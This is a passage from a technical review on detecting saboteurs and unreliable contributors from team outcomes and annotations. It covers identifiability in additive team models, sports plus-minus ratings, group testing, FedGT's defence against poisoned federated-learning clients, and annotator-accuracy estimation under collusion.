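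A model can predict a team's results accurately and still misjudge how much each action contributed. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a wildfire simulator that can return to any moment and rerun it with one firefighting agent's action changed and the same random events. The study tested four critics, which are programs trained to predict a team's result. Their predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in results, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the effect measured by replays.

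Exchange values come from recorded scores, so this error does not affect them. It is more relevant to the robot filter of Xu and colleagues, which keeps actions that a learned predictor rates as helpful. That filter uses only the sign of the rating, which an overestimate by a constant factor would not change. But Moghaddasi also found that the critics ranked the 20 available actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and had done so even before training. It remained unclear whether the ranking was right, because even 256 replays per action left too much noise to establish the true order.

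### How easy the saboteurs were

The simulated saboteurs obstruct their partners in every game and never try to look useful. This makes them close to the easiest kind to detect by averaging, and the experiments don't show how well the measure detects contributors who adapt to it.

The log also held an unusual amount of data on each cook. Franzmeyer and colleagues had each pair of cooks play ten times and averaged the scores, which cuts the noise from luck within a game by a factor of about three. If every pairing is played ten times, each cook appears in 990 games with 99 different partners. A company that records people at work gets only the shifts they happened to do, usually once each. It could make up for some of this with a longer log, but only if people keep changing partners.

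Another assumption is that a member behaves similarly across episodes, which Franzmeyer and colleagues list as a matter for future work. A planning program with a fixed setting satisfies this assumption by construction, but people do not. Carroll and colleagues saw players learn within a single game how their software partner moved and then keep out of its way. A player who learns this way contributes more in the tenth game than in the first, and perhaps more with a predictable partner than with an erratic one.

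The final test also favored the trained model, because it always played with a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves played very well with those copies but struggled with a model of a human player. A model trained to imitate 50 different cooks is probably less rigid than those agents were, but its scores do not show how well it would play with an unfamiliar partner, let alone a saboteur.

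### Work since 2024

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of these experiments and no direct comparison of EV2BC with a newer method on data that contains saboteurs. Later studies have examined related problems.

Lei, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games*, criticize EV2BC for assuming cooperation and requiring rewards. Their method, STRIL, is for zero-sum games and doesn't need to know who played. It learns a short numerical description of the strategy in each recording, then filters the recordings in one of two ways. The first discards play that looks too random and uses no scores. The second uses scores for under 5 per cent of the recordings and estimates how heavily a strategy loses by looking at the results of similar strategies. Both improved imitation in Pong, poker and Connect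 Four. The randomness test would be a poor guard against sabotage, though, because a saboteur can be predictable, such as a cook who always stands in front of the counter.

*MisoDICE* (2025) takes unlabeled recordings of cooperative play that vary in quality, labels them, and then trains a team on the result. It helps most clearly where expert play is scarce. The problem it addresses is again uneven skill rather than sabotage.

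The closest recent work on hostile team members asks what each person wants. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, suppose that member $i$ of a group of $n$ acts to increase

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

where $r_i$ is the member's own reward and $\lambda_i$ is the weight they put on everyone else's. A value of 1 means caring about the others' average reward as much as one's own, 0 is pure self-interest, and at −1 the member values harming others as much as helping themselves. A cook in the way of a partner might be after the same onion or might want the partner to fail, and games with one partner can fit both explanations. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that seeing the same people in several different groups can separate the two, provided that the groups behave differently enough.

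They tested the method on antisocial cooks in Overcooked and compared it with other ways of inferring motives. The method uses recorded actions, so the experiment doesn't test detection from scores. The method also assumes that members know one another's rewards and treat every partner with the same degree of goodwill. They found that when a method failed to separate people's own aims from their attitude to others, an agent trained to cooperate could turn out adversarial.

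## When can outcomes not separate one member from another?

In the simulated kitchens, every cook played with every other cook ten times, but ordinary logs have gaps. Some gaps only make the estimates less precise, and more games of the same sort would help. Other logs lack the kind of game needed to tell which member did the harm. That member's effect is then not identifiable, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data would determine it.

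### What the attendance list can settle

The condition is easiest to write down for additive scores, where each member brings a fixed amount to every team. Let $y_t$ be the score of game $t$, let $x_{ti}$ be 1 if member $i$ played in it and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be the member's effect. Then

$$y_t = \sum_i x_{ti}\,a_i + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, such as luck. For all games together this is $y = Xa + \varepsilon$. The membership matrix $X$ has a row for each game and a column for each member, so it is simply the attendance list in zeros and ones.

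Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, uses this model to study economists and inventors, and gives the exact condition for separating one member from the rest. The effect $a_i$ is identifiable if and only if there are weights $v$, one for each game, such that

$$X^\top v = e_i$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else. In other words, some way of adding and subtracting games must make everyone cancel out except member $i$. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo play all three possible pairings. Add the scores of Ann's two games, subtract the score of the game between Ben and Cleo, and what remains is twice Ann's effect. Without the game between Ben and Cleo, this is impossible. If both of Ann's games score 10, Ann may have added 5 points and each partner 5, or Ann 8 and each partner 2.

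Longer chains of joint projects also let us separate members' effects. In an example of Bonhomme's, workers 3 and 5 each produce something alone, which shows their individual effects. Worker 4 has a joint project with worker 3, so subtracting worker 3's effect from that project's outcome gives worker 4's. Worker 2 has worked with workers 4 and 5, so we can then work out worker 2's effect, and from that the effect of worker 1, who has worked with worker 2.

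The condition depends only on $X$. An analyst can therefore check which members a log could separate before looking at a single score.

The calculation for Ann assumes that a team whose members contribute nothing would score zero. Suppose instead that every game's score also includes an unknown baseline $\mu$, and that all teams have $m$ members. Raising every member's effect by 1 and lowering $\mu$ by $m$ then leaves every score unchanged, so only differences between members are identifiable. Exchange values also reveal only these differences.

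When roles are fixed, we also can't compare members across them. If every team consists of one cook and one waiter, adding 5 points to each cook's effect and taking 5 from each waiter's leaves every team's score the same, even when the baseline is known. With enough changes of partner, we can use the log to rank the cooks among themselves and the waiters among themselves, but not to tell whether the worst cook is worse than the worst waiter.

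### Members who always appear together

Henrik and Daniel Sedin, twin brothers who played ice hockey for the Vancouver Canucks, were almost always on the ice at the same time. Macdonald (2012), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, uses them to illustrate a problem with rating players from team results. If two players never appear apart, their columns in $X$ are identical, and only the sum of their effects is identifiable. A saboteur who takes away 5 points and an honest partner who adds 5 would have the same total effect as two players who each add nothing, or as the same pair with the roles reversed.

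Software may return an answer anyway. Ridge regression, which Macdonald uses, chooses the effects that minimise

$$\sum_t \Bigl(y_t - \sum_i x_{ti}\,a_i\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i^2$$

The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, pulls all effects towards zero, which introduces some bias but usually reduces the overall error. It also forces a unique solution, which splits credit or blame equally between inseparable players. *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) presents this as an advantage, since two centre backs who always play together might as well get identical ratings. An equal split is reasonable for a rating, but in a search for saboteurs it gives the honest partner half the blame. The equal numbers come from the penalty, not from any evidence that the two behaved alike.

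Two players who almost always play together can be told apart in principle, but only from the few games they played apart. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026), a study of basketball ratings, notes that ordinary regression estimates in this situation are right on average but extremely variable. Suppose two cooks play 1,000 games together and each plays eight games without the other. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points from game to game, the estimated difference between the cooks has a standard error of 10 points, however many more games they play together.

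The extreme case is a log in which everyone has a new identity in every game. Each column of $X$ then contains a single 1, and teammates always have identical columns. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that with such data, one can assign credit only to whole groups.

### When a saboteur looks helpful

A simple average can also mislead when the effects are identifiable. Suppose honest cooks each add 5 points to any pair, a star cook adds 20, and a saboteur takes away 5. The saboteur always plays with the star, so all the saboteur's games score 15. In nine of every ten other games, two honest cooks play together and score 10. In the tenth, the star plays with an honest cook and they score 25. The games without the saboteur therefore average 11.5 points, and the saboteur appears to improve a team by 3.5 points.

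This is an old weakness of the plus-minus statistic in sport, which credits each player with the team's scoring margin while they are playing and so overrates weak players on strong teams. Since Rosenbaum proposed it in 2004, basketball analysts have corrected for this with regression on membership, which estimates all the effects in the additive model at once. In the example, two honest cooks score 10 together, so each contributes 5. The star and an honest cook score 25, so the star contributes 20. The star and the saboteur score 15, so the saboteur must contribute −5.

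That last step works only because the star also plays with honest cooks. If the star played only with the saboteur, we could tell from the log that together they add 15, but not which of them was the saboteur. A saboteur who can choose partners may be able to keep a strong partner from playing with anyone else, which would make the correction impossible.

Regression also adjusts only for who was on the team. Bonhomme has to assume that, given the members' effects, who joins which team is unrelated to anything else that affects the team's output. A restaurant manager breaks this assumption by always sending the same honest cook to the most chaotic shifts. Those shifts would go badly with any cook, but the regression would attribute the low scores to this one, and recording more shifts would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

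### How many games it takes

Even an identifiable effect may need more games than the log contains. Suppose a suspect lowers the score by $\delta = 10$ points a game, half a soup, and scores vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 40$. These are realistic figures, since the standard deviation in Franzmeyer and colleagues' Cramped Room data with saboteurs was 40.6. If the average for everyone else is already well known, the number of the suspect's games required is

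$$n = (z_1 + z_2)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $z_1 = 1.96$ limits the chance of flagging an ordinary player to 5 per cent, and $z_2 = 0.84$ gives an 80 per cent chance of catching a saboteur. The number of games needed is $7.85 \times 16$, or about 125.

That requirement applies to one suspect chosen in advance. An analyst who tests 100 players this way would flag about five of them even if all were honest. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which raises $z_1$ to 3.48 and the requirement to about 300 games per player. Because two players share each game, the whole pool needs about 15,000 games, or three for every possible pairing.

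The number of games needed falls quickly as the effect grows. If the gap in Cramped Room was 23 points, the most that the averages allow, about 24 games would be enough to test one suspect and 57 per player to test a pool of 100. A saboteur who does 10 points of damage in one game out of ten lowers the average by 1 point, and testing one suspect would then take more than 12,000 games. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because part of the 40-point spread comes from differences between partners, which a regression can remove.

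Another way to reduce the noise is to measure something that happens more often. A hockey team scores two to four goals a game but takes roughly ten shots for every goal. When Macdonald used shots instead of goals, the standard error of Alex Ovechkin's attacking contribution fell from 0.18 to 0.07 goals per hour, which is as good as having more than six times as much data. Even with this change and four seasons of records, many players' margins of error still overlapped. A count of shots also doesn't measure how well someone shoots. In the kitchen, an analyst could count onions put in the pot as well as soups served, but a saboteur could keep the onion count high and never deliver the soup.

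When members have played different numbers of games, those with the fewest tend to have the most extreme estimates. Bonhomme found that many economists and inventors had produced only a few works, so noise inflated the apparent differences between them enough to need correcting. An analyst should therefore expect the bottom of a ranking to include newcomers who did badly by chance, along with any saboteurs.

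### Harm that belongs to a pair

All of this assumes that a member has the same effect in every team. In the earlier pool, Ann and Ben score nothing together because both go for the dish, while every other pair scores 10. The scores would be the same if Ben sabotaged Ann but worked honestly with everyone else, or if Ann did the same to Ben. So even with a complete log and no noise, we cannot tell from scores alone whether the cause was an accident, sabotage by Ben, or sabotage by Ann.

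Like exchange values, the additive model doesn't even show that the problem comes from the pair. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (2024) describes the reverse case, in which two players excel together but do less well apart. A model with one number per player may put both near the middle of the ranking. The paper proposes rating combinations of players as well as individuals.

Rating combinations of cooks takes far more data than rating individual cooks. A pool of 100 cooks has 100 individual effects but 4,950 pairs. Suppose a saboteur lowers one chosen partner's score by 20 points a game and behaves well with the other 98. The average loss across all partners is about 0.2 points a game, which is far too small to detect against a spread of 40. Testing every pair separately, with a correction for the number of tests, takes about 110 games per pair, or more than half a million games in all.

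Bonhomme reduces the number of combinations by assuming that each person belongs to one of a few types. With three types, there are only six kinds of pair to estimate. Using this approach, Bonhomme found that strong collaborators gained extra from working with each other among both economists and inventors, so the additive model described both groups only roughly. Types would also help to find a saboteur who harms all skilled partners, but not one with a grudge against a single person, because the model treats everyone of the same type alike.

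### Choosing the groups

An analyst who can decide who works with whom needs few results to identify a saboteur. The theory behind this, called group testing, began in 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed screening American soldiers for syphilis by mixing blood samples from many of them and testing the mixture. A negative result cleared everyone in the group, while a positive one meant that at least one of them was infected. Sabotage fits this model if a single saboteur is enough to spoil any group's work.

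Suppose there is exactly one saboteur among eight people. Three groups of four can identify them:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | – | – | – | – | in | in | in | in |
| Group 2 | – | – | in | in | – | – | in | in |
| Group 3 | – | in | – | in | – | in | – | in |

Each person belongs to a different set of groups. If groups 1 and 3 fail and group 2 succeeds, the saboteur is F. If all three succeed, it is A, who was in none of them.

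No design can manage with fewer than three groups. As Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, explain, $T$ tests with two possible results can produce only $2^T$ patterns, and every possible set of culprits needs a pattern of its own. Finding $k$ saboteurs among $n$ people with certainty therefore takes at least

$$T \ge \log_2 \binom{n}{k}$$

tests. One saboteur among 100 people requires at least seven tests, and 25 among 100 require at least 78. The savings shrink as saboteurs become common. Once they make up 36.9 per cent of the pool, no method that must be certain of its answer can beat testing people one at a time, even if it chooses each group after seeing the earlier results.

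To identify $k$ saboteurs with certainty in group testing with groups fixed in advance, every possible set of $k$ saboteurs must produce a different pattern of failures. If G and H always work in the same groups, outcomes cannot distinguish a set that includes G but not H from the same set with H in G's place.

Someone analyzing an offline log can't choose who worked together. If the same people keep working together, a thousand recorded teams may be less informative than the three in the table. Team size also affects how much an outcome reveals. When a quarter of the pool are saboteurs, almost every random team of ten fails, so a failure reveals very little. Results from random pairs are much more informative because more than half of the pairs succeed.

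The analyst can still clear anyone who has ever taken part in a success. This rule is simple and can be applied to an old log, but it is valid only if a saboteur spoils every group they join.

### Noise, restraint and collusion

Real results are less reliable than that. A pot may burn without any sabotage, and a strong team may succeed despite it. If a test gives the wrong result 10 per cent of the time, each result carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so the minimum number of tests nearly doubles. At 20 per cent it more than triples. *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2024) works out how many tests two standard random designs need when results can flip. The paper left open whether another design could need fewer tests, and whether any fast algorithm could find the culprits from so few.

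A saboteur may also deliberately behave well some of the time. *Probabilistic Group Testing in Distributed Computing with Attacked Workers* (Jain, Cardone and Mohajer, 2023) studies a server that splits a calculation among computers, some of which an attacker has compromised. In each period, a compromised computer returns wrong results with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise works correctly. It behaves the same way in every test within a period, so the server can't expose a computer that is currently working correctly by running more tests at once, and has to spread its tests over time. The server gives a computer a point for each period in which every test that included it failed, plus a small fraction of a point for each period in which it wasn't tested. It then flags the computers with high totals.

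The number of tests needed is at most

$$450\,(1+\beta)\,\frac{L \ln n}{\alpha}$$

where $\beta$ sets how small the chance of any mistake must be, namely $n^{-\beta}$. The constant is too large to be a practical guide. For one compromised computer among 100 that always misbehaves, and a 1 per cent chance of error, the formula allows more than 4,000 tests. What is useful is the dependence on $\alpha$: a computer that attacks one time in ten needs ten times as many tests. When the analyst has only noisy average scores, the same restraint multiplies the requirement by 100, because the number of games depends on the square of the average effect. A clear failure is much stronger evidence than a slightly lower mean.

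Jain and colleagues assume that the compromised computers do not collude. Klonowski, Kowalski and Pająk (2021), in *Generalized Framework for Group Testing*, allow something closer to collusion. In their model, an adversary can fake the result of any group that contains more than $c$ of the $k$ hidden members. They show that a fixed list of groups can still identify all the hidden members, with a number of tests proportional to $(k + k^2/c)\log(n/k)$. This works because the list includes enough groups with too few hidden members for the adversary to fake their results. However, the proof assumes that an honest test shows whether the number of hidden members in a group is odd or even, which cannot be determined from a kitchen's score.

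### A test in federated learning

Federated learning is one area of AI where the analyst can choose the groups. Several organisations, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send a server only the changes to the model. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the changes from a group of clients, which protects their privacy but hides a saboteur.

In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) arranged 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four. The server measured how well each group's combined model performed on 100 images it had kept back, decided which groups looked contaminated, and worked out which clients were probably responsible. It then removed those clients and continued training with the rest.

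In one experiment, five of the 15 clients labelled pictures of horses as deer. Without any defence, the final model misclassified 38.4 per cent of horses as deer. With the stricter of two versions of FedGT, the figure was 5.3 per cent, close to the 3.7 per cent achieved by removing exactly those five clients.

The defence also removed honest clients. The model's overall accuracy was 76.5 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent with no defence and 80.5 per cent with perfect knowledge of the culprits. Some mistakes were unavoidable because of the counting bound. There are 3,003 ways to choose five clients from 15, but eight pass-or-fail results can form only 256 patterns, so even with perfect tests, no method could name exactly the right five more than about 9 per cent of the time. Flagging extra clients is sensible when missing a saboteur would do serious harm, but many of those flagged may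 be innocent. FedGT flags all 15 clients if every group looks contaminated.

FedGT's group tests were wrong in about 2 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the data and the attack. The error rate was highest on a set of skin images in which clients' data differed greatly. Some honest clients had such unusual data that they made their groups' models worse, and FedGT flagged them as malicious. Removing them sometimes improved the model. But with five saboteurs, the stricter version of FedGT lowered average accuracy across the diagnoses from 60.3 per cent, the figure with no defence, to 54.9 per cent.

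### Pooling similar members

An analyst who can't arrange more games can instead pool data from members who seem alike. EV-Clustering, Franzmeyer and colleagues' version of this, sorts the members into a few clusters, combines the games within each cluster, and estimates one exchange value per cluster. Twenty cooks in the same cluster with ten games each are then treated as one cook with 200 games.

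The analyst doesn't know in advance who belongs together, so the method chooses the clusters that make the exchange values differ as much as possible:

$$u^* \in \arg\max_u \operatorname{Var}\bigl(EV_1(u), \dots, EV_n(u)\bigr)$$

Here $u$ assigns each member to a cluster, and $EV_i(u)$ is the exchange value of member $i$'s cluster. A random sorting mixes good and bad members, so all clusters have similar averages and the variance is low. For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each add 5 points and Sam takes away 5. If Sam has a cluster to himself and the others share one, the variance of the members' cluster averages is 18.75. If Sam shares a cluster with Ann, it falls to 6.25.

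For additive scores, Franzmeyer and colleagues show that sorting members to make the clusters differ as much as possible is the same as grouping them by their true, unseen contributions. The total variance of those contributions is fixed and equals the variance between clusters plus the variance within them, so maximizing the first minimizes the second. With noisy data, though, the same rule may group members who merely had similar luck, since that also makes the clusters differ.

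The researchers tested this on simulated cooks, knowing how helpful or obstructive each one was. With half the possible pairings in the data, clustering by scores reduced the variation in helpfulness within clusters by about 89 per cent, from 5.11 with random sorting to about 0.56. The best possible sorting gave 0.156. Half the pairings is still a lot of data, since each cook then has about 50 different partners. As the researchers removed more pairings, the clusters became more mixed and the errors in the estimated exchange values grew.

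The errors were largest when every identity appeared only once. Clustering by scores fails in that case for the same reason as regression. Both players in a good game have the same evidence in their favour, so both go into the good cluster, and the method amounts to selecting whole games. The human Overcooked games had this problem.

Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore had to add information about behaviour. They recorded how often each player chose each action in the 200 most common situations. They compressed each player's frequencies into three numbers and sorted the players into three clusters. They then adjusted the clusters to increase the differences in exchange value, with a small penalty for moving away from the original sorting. A cluster appears in many games with many partners, so its effect can be identifiable even though no single player's effect is.

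Clustering requires assuming that people who act alike contribute alike. Among the simulated cooks, clustering by behaviour alone produced highly uniform groups. The researchers caution that this may not hold for real people. They could not check it on the human games because nobody knows how much each anonymous player contributed. A saboteur who acts like an honest cook in most of those 200 situations would probably land in an honest cluster and receive the same exchange value as its other members.

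## How can bad annotators be found when nobody knows the right answers?

Preference judgements come with no score, and usually nobody has a list of correct choices to check them against. But if several annotators have judged the same items, an analyst can compare their choices and, under certain assumptions, work out how accurate each annotator is and who is answering backwards.

### Error rates without an answer key

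The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true condition. In their model, every item has a true label that nobody sees, and every annotator has an error table. For annotator $m$, the table lists

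$$e_m(k, c) = P(\text{annotator } m \text{ answers } k \mid \text{the true label is } c)$$

for every answer $k$ and every true label $c$. Someone who clicks "harmful" on everything has a 1 in the "harmful" row whatever the true label is, so their answers carry no information.

The model assumes that each annotator behaves the same way on all items with the same true label and that, given that label, different annotators make their mistakes independently.

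If the analyst knew the true labels, filling in the tables would only require counting. If the analyst knew the tables, working out the likely labels would be easy too. Since both are unknown, Dawid and Skene alternate between them, using a procedure called expectation maximization:

1. In the expectation step, the analyst takes the current error tables as correct and calculates, for each item, the probability of each possible true label.
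2. In the maximization step, the analyst takes those probabilities as correct and recalculates the tables. An item that is 70 per cent likely to be a "yes" counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no.

A majority vote can supply the first set of labels, and the two steps then repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", although it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

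### Three annotators, one of them backwards

In the simplest version, every question has two possible answers, A and B, each correct equally often, and a single number $p_i$ gives the chance that annotator $i$ is right. The expectation step then has a short formula, which Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, derive from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{A is correct}) = \frac{L_A}{L_A + L_B}$$

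$L_A$ is the product of $p_i$ for everyone who chose A and $1 - p_i$ for everyone who chose B. $L_B$ is the same product with A and B swapped.

Suppose Dora is right 90 per cent of the time, Emil 80 per cent and Finn 20 per cent. Finn is a saboteur who usually works out the correct answer and then gives the other one. All three label the same large set of items, and the analyst, who knows none of this, starts from a majority vote. The estimated accuracies develop as follows:

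| Round | Dora | Emil | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 90% | 42% |
| 2 | 83% | 89% | 28% |
| 3 | 84% | 87% | 24% |
| 4 | 86% | 84% | 22% |
| True value | 90% | 80% | 20% |

At first Finn seems to be guessing. Emil looks better than Dora because Finn's backwards answers outvote her more often than they outvote him. By the fourth round Dora ranks above Emil, and further rounds bring the estimates closer to the true values.

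There is also a direct route, which shows more clearly where the information comes from. Two independent annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$q_{jk} = p_j p_k + (1 - p_j)(1 - p_k)$$

Dora and Emil agree on 74 per cent of items, Dora and Finn on 26 per cent, and Emil and Finn on 32 per cent. The analyst can measure these rates without knowing any of the correct answers.

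To work back from these rates to the accuracies, define $w = 2p - 1$, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. The formula becomes

$$2q_{jk} - 1 = w_j w_k$$

The three rates give the products 0.48, −0.48 and −0.36. Multiplying the two that involve Dora and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only her:

$$w_{\text{Dora}}^2 = \frac{0.48 \times (-0.48)}{-0.36} = 0.64$$

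So Dora's $w$ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, Emil's is 0.6 and Finn's is −0.6, which gives the true accuracies of 90, 80 and 20 per cent. If it is −0.8, the accuracies are 10, 20 and 80 per cent. Both solutions fit the data perfectly, because reversing every sign leaves all the products unchanged.

### What a consistent inverter gives away

Finn's $w$ is as far from zero as Emil's, so his answers are just as informative once the analyst knows to reverse them. If Dora and Emil choose A, the probability that A is correct is 97.3 per cent. If Finn then chooses B, that probability rises to 99.3 per cent, as it would if a second annotator like Emil had chosen A.

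A majority vote among the three is right only 77 per cent of the time, which is worse than Dora alone. Dropping Finn and following Dora whenever she and Emil disagree gives 90 per cent. Reversing Finn's answers and then taking the majority gives 93 per cent, so deleting his data would lose a little accuracy. Several of the papers on this problem note that the best weighted vote gives each annotator a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the annotator is right. Dora gets 2.2, Emil 1.4, Finn −1.4, and someone who guesses gets zero.

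Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, saw the same symmetry in an experiment. They took 75 mammogram cases labelled by three doctors and 1,057 passages from medical records, and added simulated annotators who reversed the true label with a chosen probability. They then scored each annotator by how hard it was to predict their labels from everyone else's. The score was highest for annotators who reversed half the labels and fell equally on both sides, so an annotator who always reversed the label got the same score as one who never did.

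Reversing a deliberately wrong answer reveals the right one only when there are two options. With four, as in the crowd-worker model of Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, such an answer rules out only one option.

Burke and Klein compared voting rules in a simulation whose workers included adversaries with an average accuracy of 15 per cent. Majority voting labelled 71 per cent of questions correctly, and weighting workers by their past agreement with the consensus raised this to 78 per cent. That rule never assigns negative weights, so an adversary's vote still counts slightly towards the wrong answer. Methods based on the probability formula were a further 3 to 10 per cent better and needed fewer workers per question. However, the simulated workers made their errors independently, as the formula assumes.

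### Someone has to be trusted

Choosing between 90, 80 and 20 per cent and 10, 20 and 80 per cent requires an assumption from outside the data. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ones: that every worker does at least as well as chance, that the workers do so on average, or that one particular worker does. The first is no use in a search for saboteurs, because it rules out the possibility that Finn is one. The second picks the right solution here, because the three values of $w$ average 0.27. But if Dora and Emil were the saboteurs and Finn were honest, the recorded agreement rates would be identical, and the second assumption would wrongly identify Finn as the saboteur. The third avoids this error if the worker the analyst trusts really does do at least as well as chance.

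According to *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016), the accuracies in this model are identifiable if at least three annotators do something other than guess and their average $w$ is positive. Two annotators are too few, because Dora and Emil's agreement rate of 74 per cent could also come from one perfect annotator and another who is right 74 per cent of the time.

### When annotators collude

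Collusion breaks the assumption of independent mistakes. Suppose Finn and a friend, Gus, ignore quality and always choose whichever answer comes first alphabetically, which is right half the time. They agree with each other on every item and with Dora on half of them. The product is then 1 for Finn and Gus, and 0 for each of them paired with Dora. The only solution is that Finn and Gus are both always right (or both always wrong) and Dora is guessing.

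Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, give the agreement rate without assuming independence. If $\varepsilon_j$ is annotator $j$'s overall error rate and $\varepsilon_j(x)$ the chance of an error on item $x$, then

$$q_{jk} = 1 - \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_k + 2\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k + 2\,\text{Cov}\bigl[\varepsilon_j(x), \varepsilon_k(x)\bigr]$$

The covariance is positive when two people tend to make mistakes on the same items. For Finn and Gus it is 0.25, which raises their agreement from 50 to 100 per cent. But every pair now has an unknown covariance as well as a measured agreement rate, so with $n$ annotators there are always $n$ more unknowns than equations.

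Kleindessner and Awasthi assume that at least $n/2 + 2$ of the $n$ annotators are honest, meaning that each has a single error rate, below one half, that applies to every item. With 100 annotators, at least 52 must be honest. The others can do anything, including collude perfectly, and the analyst doesn't need to know which annotators are honest. Under this condition, the error rates have only one solution. If only half are honest, they construct a case with two solutions, in which opposite halves of the group appear reliable.

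Their guarantee is weak when data is limited. If every measured agreement rate is within $\beta$ of its true value, the estimated error rates are within a constant times $\beta^{1/4}$ of the true error rates. Since $\beta$ shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of shared items, halving the guaranteed error takes 256 times as many items. This is a worst-case bound. In experiments with adversaries on simulated and real data, the method clearly outperformed earlier ones.

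In practice, honest people often fail to meet the strict definition of honesty. Their errors also have a positive covariance when they struggle with the same difficult items or share a minority opinion. The formula can therefore show that two people depart from the consensus together, but it can't show whether they planned to.

### Reputation from conflicts

Another approach makes fewer assumptions about what bad annotators do. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) treats anyone whose labels don't follow the pattern of the honest majority as an adversary, and finds adversaries by counting conflicts. In its soft-penalty algorithm, when workers disagree on an item, each side gets a penalty of 1, split equally among the workers on that side. If five workers say yes and one says no, each of the five gets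 a penalty of 0.2 and the one gets a penalty of 1. A worker's final penalty is the average over all the disputed items they labelled.

A small group can defeat this rule by outnumbering the honest workers on each item. Suppose 100 honest workers label five items each, giving each of 100 items five correct labels, and six colluders give the wrong label to all 100. The honest workers average a penalty of 1/5 and the colluders 1/6. Removing the workers with the highest penalties would therefore remove honest workers, even though the colluders make up less than 6 per cent of the workforce.

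Jagabathula and colleagues designed the hard-penalty algorithm for this situation. It assigns each side's whole penalty to one worker on that side, spreads these penalties as evenly as possible, and adds up each worker's penalties instead of averaging them. In the example, 100 honest workers can take one penalty each for the correct side, but the 100 penalties for the wrong side must be split among only six colluders, who get about 17 each. Without averaging, however, even honest workers risk a high total if they label many disputed items.

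On five real datasets, discarding up to ten workers with these algorithms improved the accuracy of standard ways of combining labels by 9.8 per cent on average. Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that when honest workers make no mistakes, $k$ adversaries who can see the honest labels can choose their own so that an analyst can do no better than guessing at random when trying to tell them from $k$ honest workers.

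### When most annotators are dishonest

Honest raters may be in the minority, as when sellers reviewing their own products outnumber ordinary customers. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) assume that only a fraction $\alpha$ of raters are reliable and that the rest may collude, knowing fully how the reliable ones behave. If $\alpha$ is below a half, the adversaries can copy the honest group's behaviour exactly but shuffle the items, praising item 7 where honest raters praise item 3. Both groups are then equally consistent, and the honest one cannot be identified from the ratings alone.

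The project manager can find bad annotators by rating a few items too, after everyone else has finished so that adversaries can't adapt. Reliable raters should roughly agree on which items are better, though some may be harsher than others, so they form a cluster containing at least a fraction $\alpha$ of all raters. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters can be that large. If a quarter of the raters are reliable, there are at most four candidate clusters, and the manager can use their own ratings to decide which one to believe.

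Finding the clusters is difficult because two raters in a large project will almost never have rated the same item. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore estimate the whole table of raters and items at once, on the condition that its rows follow only a few underlying patterns. They prove that, with a probability of 99 per cent, this finds a chosen fraction $\beta$ of items whose average quality is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the true best, provided that each rater and the manager rate at least on the order of

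$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

items respectively. Neither number grows with the size of the dataset. They can still be enormous. With a quarter of raters reliable, half the items wanted and a permitted loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas give roughly 900 ratings for the manager and 1.3 million for each rater, before any constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues think that the requirement for raters could probably come down, while the manager's is close to the minimum. The procedure also returns a list of good items, not a list of saboteurs. For someone assembling training data, that may be all they need.

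*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) replaces the manager's ratings with one trusted annotator. It uses the full error tables of Dawid and Skene. With $K$ possible answers, each honest annotator is described by a list of $K^2$ numbers, and multiplying two such lists entry by entry and summing gives the pair's agreement rate. The honest annotators' columns in the table of agreement rates therefore share a simple structure, which the columns of adversaries who break the model generally lack. Subspace clustering uses this difference to split the annotators into two groups, and the method treats the trusted annotator's group as honest.

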